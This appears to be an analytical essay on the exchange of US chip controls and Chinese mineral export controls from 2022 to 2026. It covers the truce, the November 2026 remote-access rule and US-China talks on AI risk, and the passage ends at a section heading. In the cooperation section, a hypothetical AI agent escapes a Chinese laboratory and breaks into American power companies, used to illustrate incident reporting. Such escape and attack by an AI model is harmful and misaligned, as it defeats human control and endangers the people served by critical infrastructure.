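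American reprisals for Chinese controls are much harder to find before 2025. BIS tightened its chip rules 106 days after the gallium announcement in 2023 and 109 days after the antimony announcement in 2024, but it justified both packages on military grounds. Washington began to retaliate in 2025, when it used the software and ethane controls as leverage against China's rare earth restrictions. On 10 October, the day after China's rare earth package, President Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff, which he presented as retaliation, and promised export controls on "any and all critical software".

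Tit for tat also means returning cooperation for cooperation, and the record on that is patchier. In June 2025 China agreed to issue rare earth licences, while Washington lifted its newest controls and agreed to license the H20. Both sides made these concessions only after bargaining. Beijing then steered Chinese companies away from the H20, though probably more to protect Huawei than to retaliate.

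### Do they grow?

China's moves took more severe legal forms over the three years. China began with a trade complaint, then required export licences, then banned exports to one country, and finally claimed control over goods made abroad. The increase was uneven, since the graphite licences mattered less than the earlier gallium ones, but by early 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) already described "a troubling new level of severity".

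American restrictions grew too. According to CSIS, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Washington listed many of these companies for helping Russia get around export controls, so the chip dispute accounts for only part of the increase.

The Swedish National China Centre (2025) counts five rounds of escalation beginning in February 2025. In the first, Trump added a 10 per cent tariff to all Chinese imports, and China answered with tariffs of 10 to 15 per cent on a limited range of goods, including energy products. That April, China matched a US increase of 34 percentage points. But the United States had bought about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024 and sold it only about $143 billion, so the Chinese tariff covered roughly a third as much trade. Counting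 tariffs alone, China's responses were much smaller than the US measures.

This helps explain why China paired its tariffs with controls on minerals, where its position is stronger. Smith notes that the two sides in an arms race may build different things, as when castle designers competed with the makers of siege equipment. But their moves then have no common unit. Nobody can say how many percentage points of tariff equal a licence requirement for dysprosium, and a count of five rounds or 264 companies doesn't help. The table therefore can't be used to calculate whether kl is larger than ab.

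Both of the big rounds in 2025 ended in a retreat, which is some indirect evidence against an unstable exchange, where each response should be larger than the last. The June deal came within weeks of the software controls, and the October package led to a bargain that *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) describes as a tentative one-year suspension. Costs very likely played a part, since car plants had closed for lack of magnets and Chinese exporters were losing sales. In Richardson's model, this means the cost terms a and b were large enough to stop both rounds.

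China's October package went well beyond its April licensing requirements, but most of the October rules never took effect, so the threats grew more than the actual restrictions did. Two rounds are too few to show whether a third would go further.

### Does each move cause the next?

#### The American schedule

The main objection to the idea of a cycle is that the United States would have tightened its chip controls anyway. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to an argument about the importance of advanced computing that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made in autumn 2022, and says two years of steady regulation followed. BIS updated its rule in October 2023 largely because Nvidia had designed chips that the first version did not cover. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that controls meant for a narrow set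 of technologies gradually widened to cover large parts of the chip industry. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) called even the Affiliates Rule a "long-predicted move".

This objection is largely right for the period up to the end of 2024. There is little sign that a Chinese mineral control caused any American chip rule in those years. In Richardson's model, that means k was close to zero and g was large. With k at zero, kl is also zero, and the exchange cannot escalate without limit however strongly China reacts. Chinese restrictions rise in response to American ones, which rise for reasons other than Chinese retaliation, so the table up to December 2024 shows the United States leading and China following.

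A slower cycle may also have been under way in the same years. CSIS reports that the controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, including some that had not been fully committed to the effort. After Washington briefly cut off chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to domestic developers, and the urgency continued after Washington restored access. Chinese progress on substitutes gives Washington a reason to control more tools and materials, which gives Chinese firms another reason to replace them. This cycle runs over years and needs no retaliation, so it doesn't appear in the table. It will also be harder to end by negotiation, because neither government can undo what its engineers have learned.

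#### The Chinese system

A similar objection applies to China, which began building its export control system before the chip rules. AJOT's *After China's mineral export ban, how else could it respond* notes that China's dual-use regulation was already in force when the American package of December 2024 came out. That helps explain how MOFCOM could issue a ban so quickly, but not why it picked 3 December or singled out the United States.

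According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a MOFCOM spokesman cited both diversion and the Affiliates Rule as reasons for the October 2025 package. Both reasons are believable. American moves very probably determined when China acted and, in December 2024, whom it targeted, but China would have had a licensing system for minerals even without them.

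#### 2025

In May and June 2025, and again that October, American and Chinese officials were reacting to each other's restrictions, so "cycle" is an accurate word for those periods.

It is less clear which of Jervis's models fits those weeks. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* warned in 2025 that a reactive American approach could deepen "a cycle of retaliation". The Affiliates Rule did bring a much larger Chinese response, as the spiral model predicts. But that response then worked. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington sought a détente in technology because the rare earth controls had "spooked" it, which from Beijing's side looks like successful deterrence. An official in either capital could therefore cite 2025 to argue for firmness.

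Misperception seems to have been a secondary cause. Other MIT OpenCourseWare course notes use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and call those that come from real competition for security "tragic spirals". The dispute over the May guidance may well have been a misunderstanding, but the wider dispute looks more like a tragic spiral, because each government has said fairly openly what it wants and the other has good reason to dislike it.

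### Who began?

The United States appears to move first because the table starts on 7 October 2022. It also moves first if the story starts in 2019, when it put Huawei on the Entity List, or in 2020, when it issued its rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) judged the October 2022 rules the most restrictive since the 2020 rule. China appears to move first if the story starts with *Made in China 2025* or with the halt in rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010.

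Each government starts its account of the dispute at the point that suits it. According to Trivium China (2025), Beijing believed in October 2025 that the United States kept launching new attacks while pretending to negotiate. Trump's account of his 100 per cent tariff began with China's rare earth package of the day before. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan began his analysis with the US Affiliates Rule, while many in Washington saw the Chinese package as "disproportionate escalation", according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. This fits Jervis's finding that states tend to exaggerate how reasonable their own position is and how hostile the other side's intentions are.

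The same thing happens in the game between two tit-for-tat players. An observer who starts watching in round 3 sees B defect first, and one who starts in round 4 sees A defect first, although both players are following the same rule. The starting date affects which side appears to be the aggressor, but not the lags between moves or the lack of evidence that Chinese mineral controls caused the American chip rules of 2023 and 2024. It also does not affect who could stop the reprisals, since either player in the game can end them by not retaliating against one defection.

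## The truce since November 2025 and what it shows

The United States and China paused most of their reprisals in November 2025, and the truce has lasted 13 months. Its hardest test came in November 2026, when Washington issued a new chip rule three days before the two presidents were due to meet. China threatened countermeasures, then a week later extended one of its concessions.

### Two accounts of one deal

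Presidents Trump and Xi settled the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after their officials had negotiated the details in Kuala Lumpur. Each government published its own account of the deal, and MOFCOM's listed three exchanges. The United States would drop a 10 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl and keep a further 24 per cent suspended, and China would adjust its own tariffs to match. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China would do the same with the export controls it had announced on 9 October. Both would suspend their measures against each other's shipping.

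The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covers the same exchanges but adds Chinese promises that MOFCOM did not mention. China would issue general licences for minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028. It would also suspend or remove all non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025. Read literally, that includes the April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths, which China has kept. On the investigations, MOFCOM mentioned only "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises", which may or may not include the Nvidia case.

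The export control promises in both accounts have held up better than those found only in the American one. China suspended its October controls on 7 November 2025. The American pause on the Affiliates Rule began three days later, and MOFCOM welcomed the pause, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). But only some exporters have received general licences, and the Nvidia case is still open.

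| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rare earth package | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| China's licences for seven rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | In force |
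| SAMR's investigation of Nvidia | Open |
| US Affiliates Rule | Paused as part of the truce |
| US chip and toolmaking rules of 2022 to 2024 | In force, with looser licensing for the H200 |

The military ban still affects companies outside both countries. The German law firm GvW (2025) notes that the ban forbids passing on any Chinese dual-use item to the US armed forces, including the magnets China has controlled since April 2025. A German manufacturer can now resell Chinese gallium to an American phone company, but not Chinese dysprosium magnets to the US Navy.

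China suspended its October controls without repealing them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the suspension covers six announcements and gives the two sides time to negotiate. If MOFCOM does nothing on 10 January, the controls return, so Beijing can restore them without announcing new retaliation.

Neither account includes an American promise not to issue new chip controls or a Chinese promise not to act against American allies. China restricted dual-use exports to Japan two months into the truce. Each side later accused the other of breaking the spirit of the deal, but could rarely point to a published commitment that the other had broken.

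### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May summit, MOFCOM said the two sides would keep carrying out their earlier agreements and would set up a board of trade and a board of investment. They also agreed in principle to cut tariffs on an equal scale, and the United States guaranteed supplies of aircraft engines and parts to China.

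The engine guarantee shows how closely the two countries depend on each other. Washington had briefly cut off engines for Chinese airliners in 2025. Jet engines also need yttrium, which American companies were then struggling to get from China. Each government could therefore eventually ground some of the other's aircraft, and each wanted a promise that the other would not.

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months past its original end. The extension mostly prolonged the negotiations and was too short for companies on either side to plan around. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who thought the leaders might bargain right up to the January deadline and said export controls had replaced tariffs as the main source of tension.

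The two governments formalised the extension on 9 November, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). MOFCOM carried out its part that day by continuing to suspend the October rare earth controls. The new board of trade held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, and BIS issued its new rule three days later.

### The remote-access rule of 16 November

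Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. Wiley, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export. BIS reasoned that the customer receives no controlled item.

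The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) works around that decision by controlling chips according to how a data centre will use them. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence instead.

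Existing suppliers have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence for the Chinese customers they already serve. By this count the deadline is 17 February 2027, more than five weeks after the truce runs out. BIS will review applications case by case rather than presume denial, so it can approve some of this business.

The rule exempts computing used for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products an app shows its users. That is a large exemption, since recommendations are central to the business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. They can keep renting chips abroad for that purpose, but above the threshold they need a licence to train a new language model on them.

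Other parts of the rule control the supply of chips to places from which they might reach China. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and certain reports are filed. BIS also made it harder for some chip designers to show that a chip they order from a foreign plant is not a controlled accelerator. It threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

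The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The formal rules therefore loosened for most countries on the same day they tightened for China.

#### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A volume of computing becomes significant above 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To turn that into a number of chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

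number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips. Reaching the same total would take about 2,400 of the older A100s but only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 760 H200s cost roughly $19 million to $23 million, which a large internet company would consider a small order.

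Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data centre in Malaysia with 5,000 H200s and rents 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the company needs a licence by February. A contract for 750 chips would fall just under the threshold. The company can't avoid the licence requirement by putting 500 chips in each of two data centres that share work over a network, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

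The threshold is low but would not have stopped every model that worried Washington. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster was 2.7 times the new threshold. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. With 758 H800s, the number at the threshold, it would have taken about five months. A developer could have tolerated that in 2024, but the limit is a serious constraint on today's leading models because they need far more computing.

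The threshold matters less for running finished models than for training them. A company can split the work of running a model among separate clusters because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. It could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold with each one. The rule therefore restricts training most, which is also the task for which Chinese chips are the weakest substitute.

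### China's reply

MOFCOM responded on 17 November by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also said the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached. MOFCOM warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

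China's complaint about US long-arm jurisdiction is fair, but China weakened it by issuing Notice 61, which extends Chinese controls to goods made abroad.

MOFCOM did not specify the countermeasures, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) noted. It also made its warning conditional. BIS had issued the rule, but it was not yet in force, so Washington could still have delayed it without much embarrassment to either side.

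Washington did not delay the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader before. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi spoke of managing differences while Trump asked China to do more for American farmers. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

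On 24 November MOFCOM extended its other suspension, covering gallium, germanium and antimony, until 27 January. That is 17 days after the rare earth suspension ends. The original end dates in November were also 17 days apart, so the gap has no obvious significance. Alaska Native News reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent tariff on China.

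#### Has a countermeasure followed?

China does not appear to have announced any countermeasure to the rule by 5 December, 19 days after BIS issued it. That is slower than usual for China. Of the 11 Chinese moves between 2022 and 2025 with a plausible trigger and a known lag, ten came within 16 days of the trigger. The exception was the first, the WTO complaint of December 2022.

That comparison overstates how often China retaliates, because it leaves out the many American steps that China ignored, including dozens of Entity List additions. China's silence in this case is still somewhat informative, because MOFCOM had publicly promised to respond and its stated condition had been met.

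MOFCOM could respond more quietly by slowing down magnet licences, which outsiders would learn of only from customs figures published weeks later. Beijing has fewer ways to respond through Nvidia than a year ago. The company announced on the same day as MOFCOM's threat that it had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, so there were no H200 sales left to block.

### Three readings of November

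#### Mutual vulnerability

The simplest explanation for the truce is that each side learned in 2025 that the other could hurt it badly. Car plants closed for lack of magnets, and Chinese chip designers briefly lost access to the American software they use. On this reading, China held back in November because a new mineral cut-off would prompt new American controls, and the United States kept its rule fairly narrow for the same reason.

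Mutual vulnerability doesn't stop every hostile act. Suppose Washington puts the value of a new control at G, the chance that China will answer by cutting off minerals at p, and the cost of a cut-off at C. It will then issue the control if

G > p × C

A control on rented chips may be worth having if the chance that Beijing responds by stopping all mineral exports is 5 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent. Beijing is very unlikely to do that over one rule with an exemption for recommender systems, so the rule goes ahead. A ban on all chipmaking tools would make such a response much more likely. This kind of deterrence limits how far new controls can go but still allows narrower ones.

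The political scientist Glenn Snyder made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small conventional one. If the same is true of export controls, the likely result is a truce with frequent minor violations, which is a fair description of 2026.

Mutual vulnerability is less stable here than in Snyder's nuclear case, because a country can weaken a supply threat by finding other suppliers. Mineral cut-offs encourage investment in mines elsewhere, and chip bans send customers to Huawei. A government that waits too long may therefore find that its threat no longer deters anyone.

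#### Waiting for January

Beijing may have been waiting for a better time to act. The rare earth suspension ends on 10 January, the mineral suspension on 27 January and the grace period for existing data centres on 17 February. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chinese companies can keep using much of the computing they already rent until February, so China loses little by waiting and can present its demands when the truce is up for renewal.

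This is more plausible because BIS reviews licence applications case by case under the American rule, so Washington can offer generous approvals without withdrawing the rule. China's October 2025 package had a similar design, with its most disruptive parts due to start after a summit.

The extension of 24 November is weak evidence for this reading, because the two sides had already agreed in September to extend the truce to January, and China was probably keeping that promise. At most, the extension suggests that the rule did not anger Beijing enough to make it break the promise. The extension of 9 November came a week before the rule, so it is not evidence of China's reaction.

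#### A truce that hides preparation

A third view is that neither side has given up anything and both are using the truce to prepare. The newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) leans toward this view when it calls the short extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". China's blacklisting of MP Materials and other American rare earth companies in June fits well, because those companies are trying to make China's controls ineffective. American spending on mines and stockpiles also fits.

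This preparation is clearly happening, and it is compatible with the other two explanations. A government can be deterred this winter and use the time to become harder to deter. But if preparation is the main purpose, the truce should become less stable as soon as one side thinks it can do without the other's goods.

Mutual vulnerability probably explains why the truce exists, and the January deadlines explain China's behaviour in November. The next few weeks should help to distinguish between these explanations. If Beijing was waiting for the deadlines, it should demand a concession on the remote-access rule in return for another extension, or act when the suspensions run out. If it extends them again and gets nothing in return, that would suggest the threat of 17 November was mostly for show and China is more afraid of a new round than it admits.

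### Did the mineral threat restrain American chip controls?

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that Chinese retaliation got Washington to ease its controls. Both governments say that Washington suspended the rule as part of a deal in which China suspended its rare earth controls. BIS had issued the rule only six weeks earlier, and it is hard to think of another reason for suspending it so soon.

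The remote-access rule may also have been late. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share it with industry as early as September. It came out in November, after the Washington summit. But the September date was for sharing a draft, not publishing the rule, and export rules often slip by a couple of months for routine reasons.

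A month after the truce began, Washington let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far better chip than it had allowed before. This could have been a reward for keeping minerals flowing, but Washington might have approved the sales anyway because of Nvidia's lobbying, the 25 per cent charge or the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology.

Washington still tightened its controls more than once during the truce. In May 2026 it moved to close a loophole that had let the overseas units of Chinese companies obtain chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The November rule went further. BIS issued it 413 days after the Affiliates Rule, almost the same as the 412 days between its chip packages of October 2023 and December 2024. These dates show little sign that the mineral threat slowed the American schedule.

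The November rule looks like a deliberate decision to risk Chinese retaliation, whereas the May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips might have been an accident by an agency that had not heard about the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had announced the truce extension himself, so the rule came from the people who knew most about the risk.

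American politics had changed as well. Jensen Huang, the chip industry's best-known critic of the controls, had left Nvidia the week before, and the Democrats had just won control of Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule within hours as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the shift in Washington to test the détente further. If Huang's influence had been holding back the controls, his departure explains the rule's timing better than any change in the mineral threat, which was about as strong in November as in September.

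The threat seems to have restrained the broadest American measures but not the narrower ones. It very probably keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold. It may also have discouraged new controls on chipmaking tools or software, though nobody can count the rules officials decided not to write. It did not stop Washington from closing gaps in existing controls, which is roughly what the inequality above would predict.

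### How fast each lever is weakening

China's hold on gallium looks the easiest to break. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to back a plant in Western Australia designed to recover 100 tonnes of gallium a year from an existing alumina refinery, about five times what the United States uses. Stockpiling gallium is also cheap. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals for manufacturers, and a year's supply of gallium at 2025 import prices would cost less than a thousandth of that.

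While the truce suspends the ban, American civilian buyers can stockpile Chinese metal. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can still slow them down, because it sees the end-use documents for each licence and can refuse orders that look like hoarding.

Magnets will take longer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials and guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. Without the guarantee, Chinese producers could drive a new competitor out of business by cutting prices, as has happened to rare earth mines before. With this support, MP plans to start up a second factory in 2028 and raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. That is about 830 tonnes a month, more than the roughly 640 tonnes China shipped to the United States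 in July 2026.

Heavy rare earths are the hardest part of building a supply chain outside China. The Australian company Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, the first commercial output outside China, but the volumes are small. Without dysprosium or terbium, a magnet factory in Texas can make magnets for headphones but not many for car motors. The IEA projects that existing non-Chinese producers will meet less than a fifth of magnet demand outside China in 2035. This projection leaves out most new projects, so it is probably too pessimistic, but it gives a rough idea of how much capacity still has to be built.

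China's dependence on American chips is also shrinking, from a much larger gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. (The two figures for 2025 don't agree, and Kessler had an interest in a low one.)

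A 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500. Huawei's planned output for the year would therefore total about 7.5 billion TPP, compared with about 9.5 billion for the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. Even if Huawei met its target, a whole year's production of its main AI chip would provide less computing power than the Nvidia chips that Beijing had left in storage.

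Doubling each year is fast, but Nvidia's revenue also doubled in the year to October 2026, and its newer chips do more computing per dollar. China may be getting closer to meeting its everyday needs without gaining on American AI companies.

| Lever | Main substitute | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese gallium | Recovery at Australian and other refineries; stockpiles | Within a few years |
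| Chinese magnets | MP Materials' second factory | From 2028 |
| Chinese heavy rare earths | Lynas and newer projects | Probably the 2030s |
| US chips for running models | Huawei and other Chinese chips | Already under way |
| US chips for training large models | Better Chinese chips, memory and tools | Unclear |

None of these substitutes will change the balance by 10 January. Over a few years, though, China seems likely to lose its leverage over American gallium buyers before the United States loses its leverage over Chinese developers of large models. If Chinese officials see it the same way, they have good reason to ask for a substantial concession this winter, such as access to high-bandwidth memory, while American factories still need Chinese magnets.

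## Whether the exchange reduces the room for cooperation on AI risk

Some analysts argue that the exchange of controls also makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the dangers of AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people carry out cyberattacks. The argument has three premises:

1. American chip controls bring Chinese reprisals.
2. Reprisals make the two governments distrust each other, or lead one of them to suspend talks.
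3. Agreements on AI risk need that trust or those talks.

The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin and the analyst Paul Triolo argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that American efforts to hold China back are counterproductive and that the two countries should work together on AI safety. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told a conference in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting joint work on AI risks.

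### From talks to verified limits

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a meeting to inspections of each other's data centres, and some forms need far more trust than others.

| Form of cooperation | What each side has to do | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Send officials | One round in Geneva in 2024; further exchanges in New York in September 2026 |
| Incident notification | Report accidents quickly and honestly | Channel agreed; staffing and triggers not public |
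| Shared safety research | Reveal some testing methods | Washington expects an exchange; no published result |
| Limits on military use | Keep a promise the other side can't check | Joint position on nuclear weapons since 2024; a wider American claim in November 2026 |
| Verified limits on development | Let the other side check chips or data centres | No public negotiations |

Even incident notification needs some trust. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts breaking into American power companies. Before they hear from Beijing, American officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect China to report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, and to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident 30 per cent of the time. If Beijing calls to report an accident, then

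chance of a deliberate attack = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/3

The call cuts the estimate from 60 to 33 per cent, which might be enough to stop a counterattack. If officials think Beijing would lie 80 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 57 per cent and the channel is nearly worthless. A trusted channel also has a drawback, because officials would treat silence as a sign of guilt. In the first case, the estimate would rise to 91 per cent if Beijing did not call.

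### What the two governments have agreed

#### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, 29 days after BIS tightened its chip rules. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced he would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50 per cent. Both governments called the talks constructive, but the White House said US officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China's foreign ministry said its officials had taken a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI. They later agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office.

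In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published nearly the same sentence about this and added that they should develop military AI prudently. Neither government withdrew the statement after the US chip controls and the Chinese mineral ban of early December. The promise was easy to keep, since neither government was known to want computers to make launch decisions and neither could check whether the other complied.

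#### Washington, September 2026

AI talks resumed as part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during their trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two agreements, one to set up a regular dialogue and the other to open a channel for reporting incidents.

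The official accounts match in substance but differ in terminology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes a White House fact sheet that announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". According to the fact sheet, both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI.

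The difference may be only branding. But if officials took the American name literally, the channel would cover only the most advanced systems, while the Chinese wording could include an accident with a fairly ordinary model. The difference is also a small sign that the White House may have overstated what China accepted, which matters for its November claims.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed unsettled questions, including which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due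 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

#### Shenzhen, November 2026

After his meeting with Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that the two had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they had not got into the definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

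China's official account mentions no guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, Trump names superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation, but the English version omits this.

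The military pledge appears only in the American account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an air campaign and the drones then chose their own targets, the campaign would satisfy the second version but not the first.

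Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to cover either version, so Bessent's account may well be accurate. But China has not published a military commitment that anyone could hold it to. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

#### Did the November dialogue take place?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign that the separate round of talks planned for November took place. Sing Tao Daily reported in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control (*中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation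 and competition*, 2026). Xinhua's accounts of the summit do not mention a round of talks. Five days later Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for November.

Officials may have met quietly, or may count the presidents' conversation as the round. If the round was delayed, the chip dispute is only one possible reason, since neither government seems to have had details ready.

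### Do reprisals reach the AI talks?

China has retaliated against the broadest American controls, but it ignored dozens of smaller steps and does not appear to have retaliated against the remote-access rule of November 2026. Washington can therefore close some loopholes without provoking a reprisal that might damage AI talks.

The second premise is weaker. China has apparently never responded to a chip control by suspending talks on AI, though for most of 2025, when its reprisals were most severe, there were no AI talks to suspend. The best test therefore came three days after BIS issued the remote-access rule, when Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI safety. Five days after the summit, Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted several more Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. China does not appear to have withdrawn from the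 dialogue over that either.

Reprisals could still do harm by adding to distrust, but distrust has many other causes. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed several other quarrels from the weeks before the May summit, which went ahead despite them. Washington had sanctioned Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and a White House memo had accused Chinese organisations of stealing advanced AI on an "industrial scale".

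A defender of the argument could reply that chip controls do a special kind of damage because they concern AI itself. If Chinese officials believe Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI, they have reason to suspect an American safety proposal has the same purpose. A limit on the size of new models, for example, would suit whichever country was ahead. China's complaint in Geneva fits this view, since its diplomats used part of the only round of talks under Biden to object to American restrictions. This is a good reply, but it applies much more to limits on development than to an alert system, which doesn't slow anyone down.

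### The suspension of arms control talks over Taiwan

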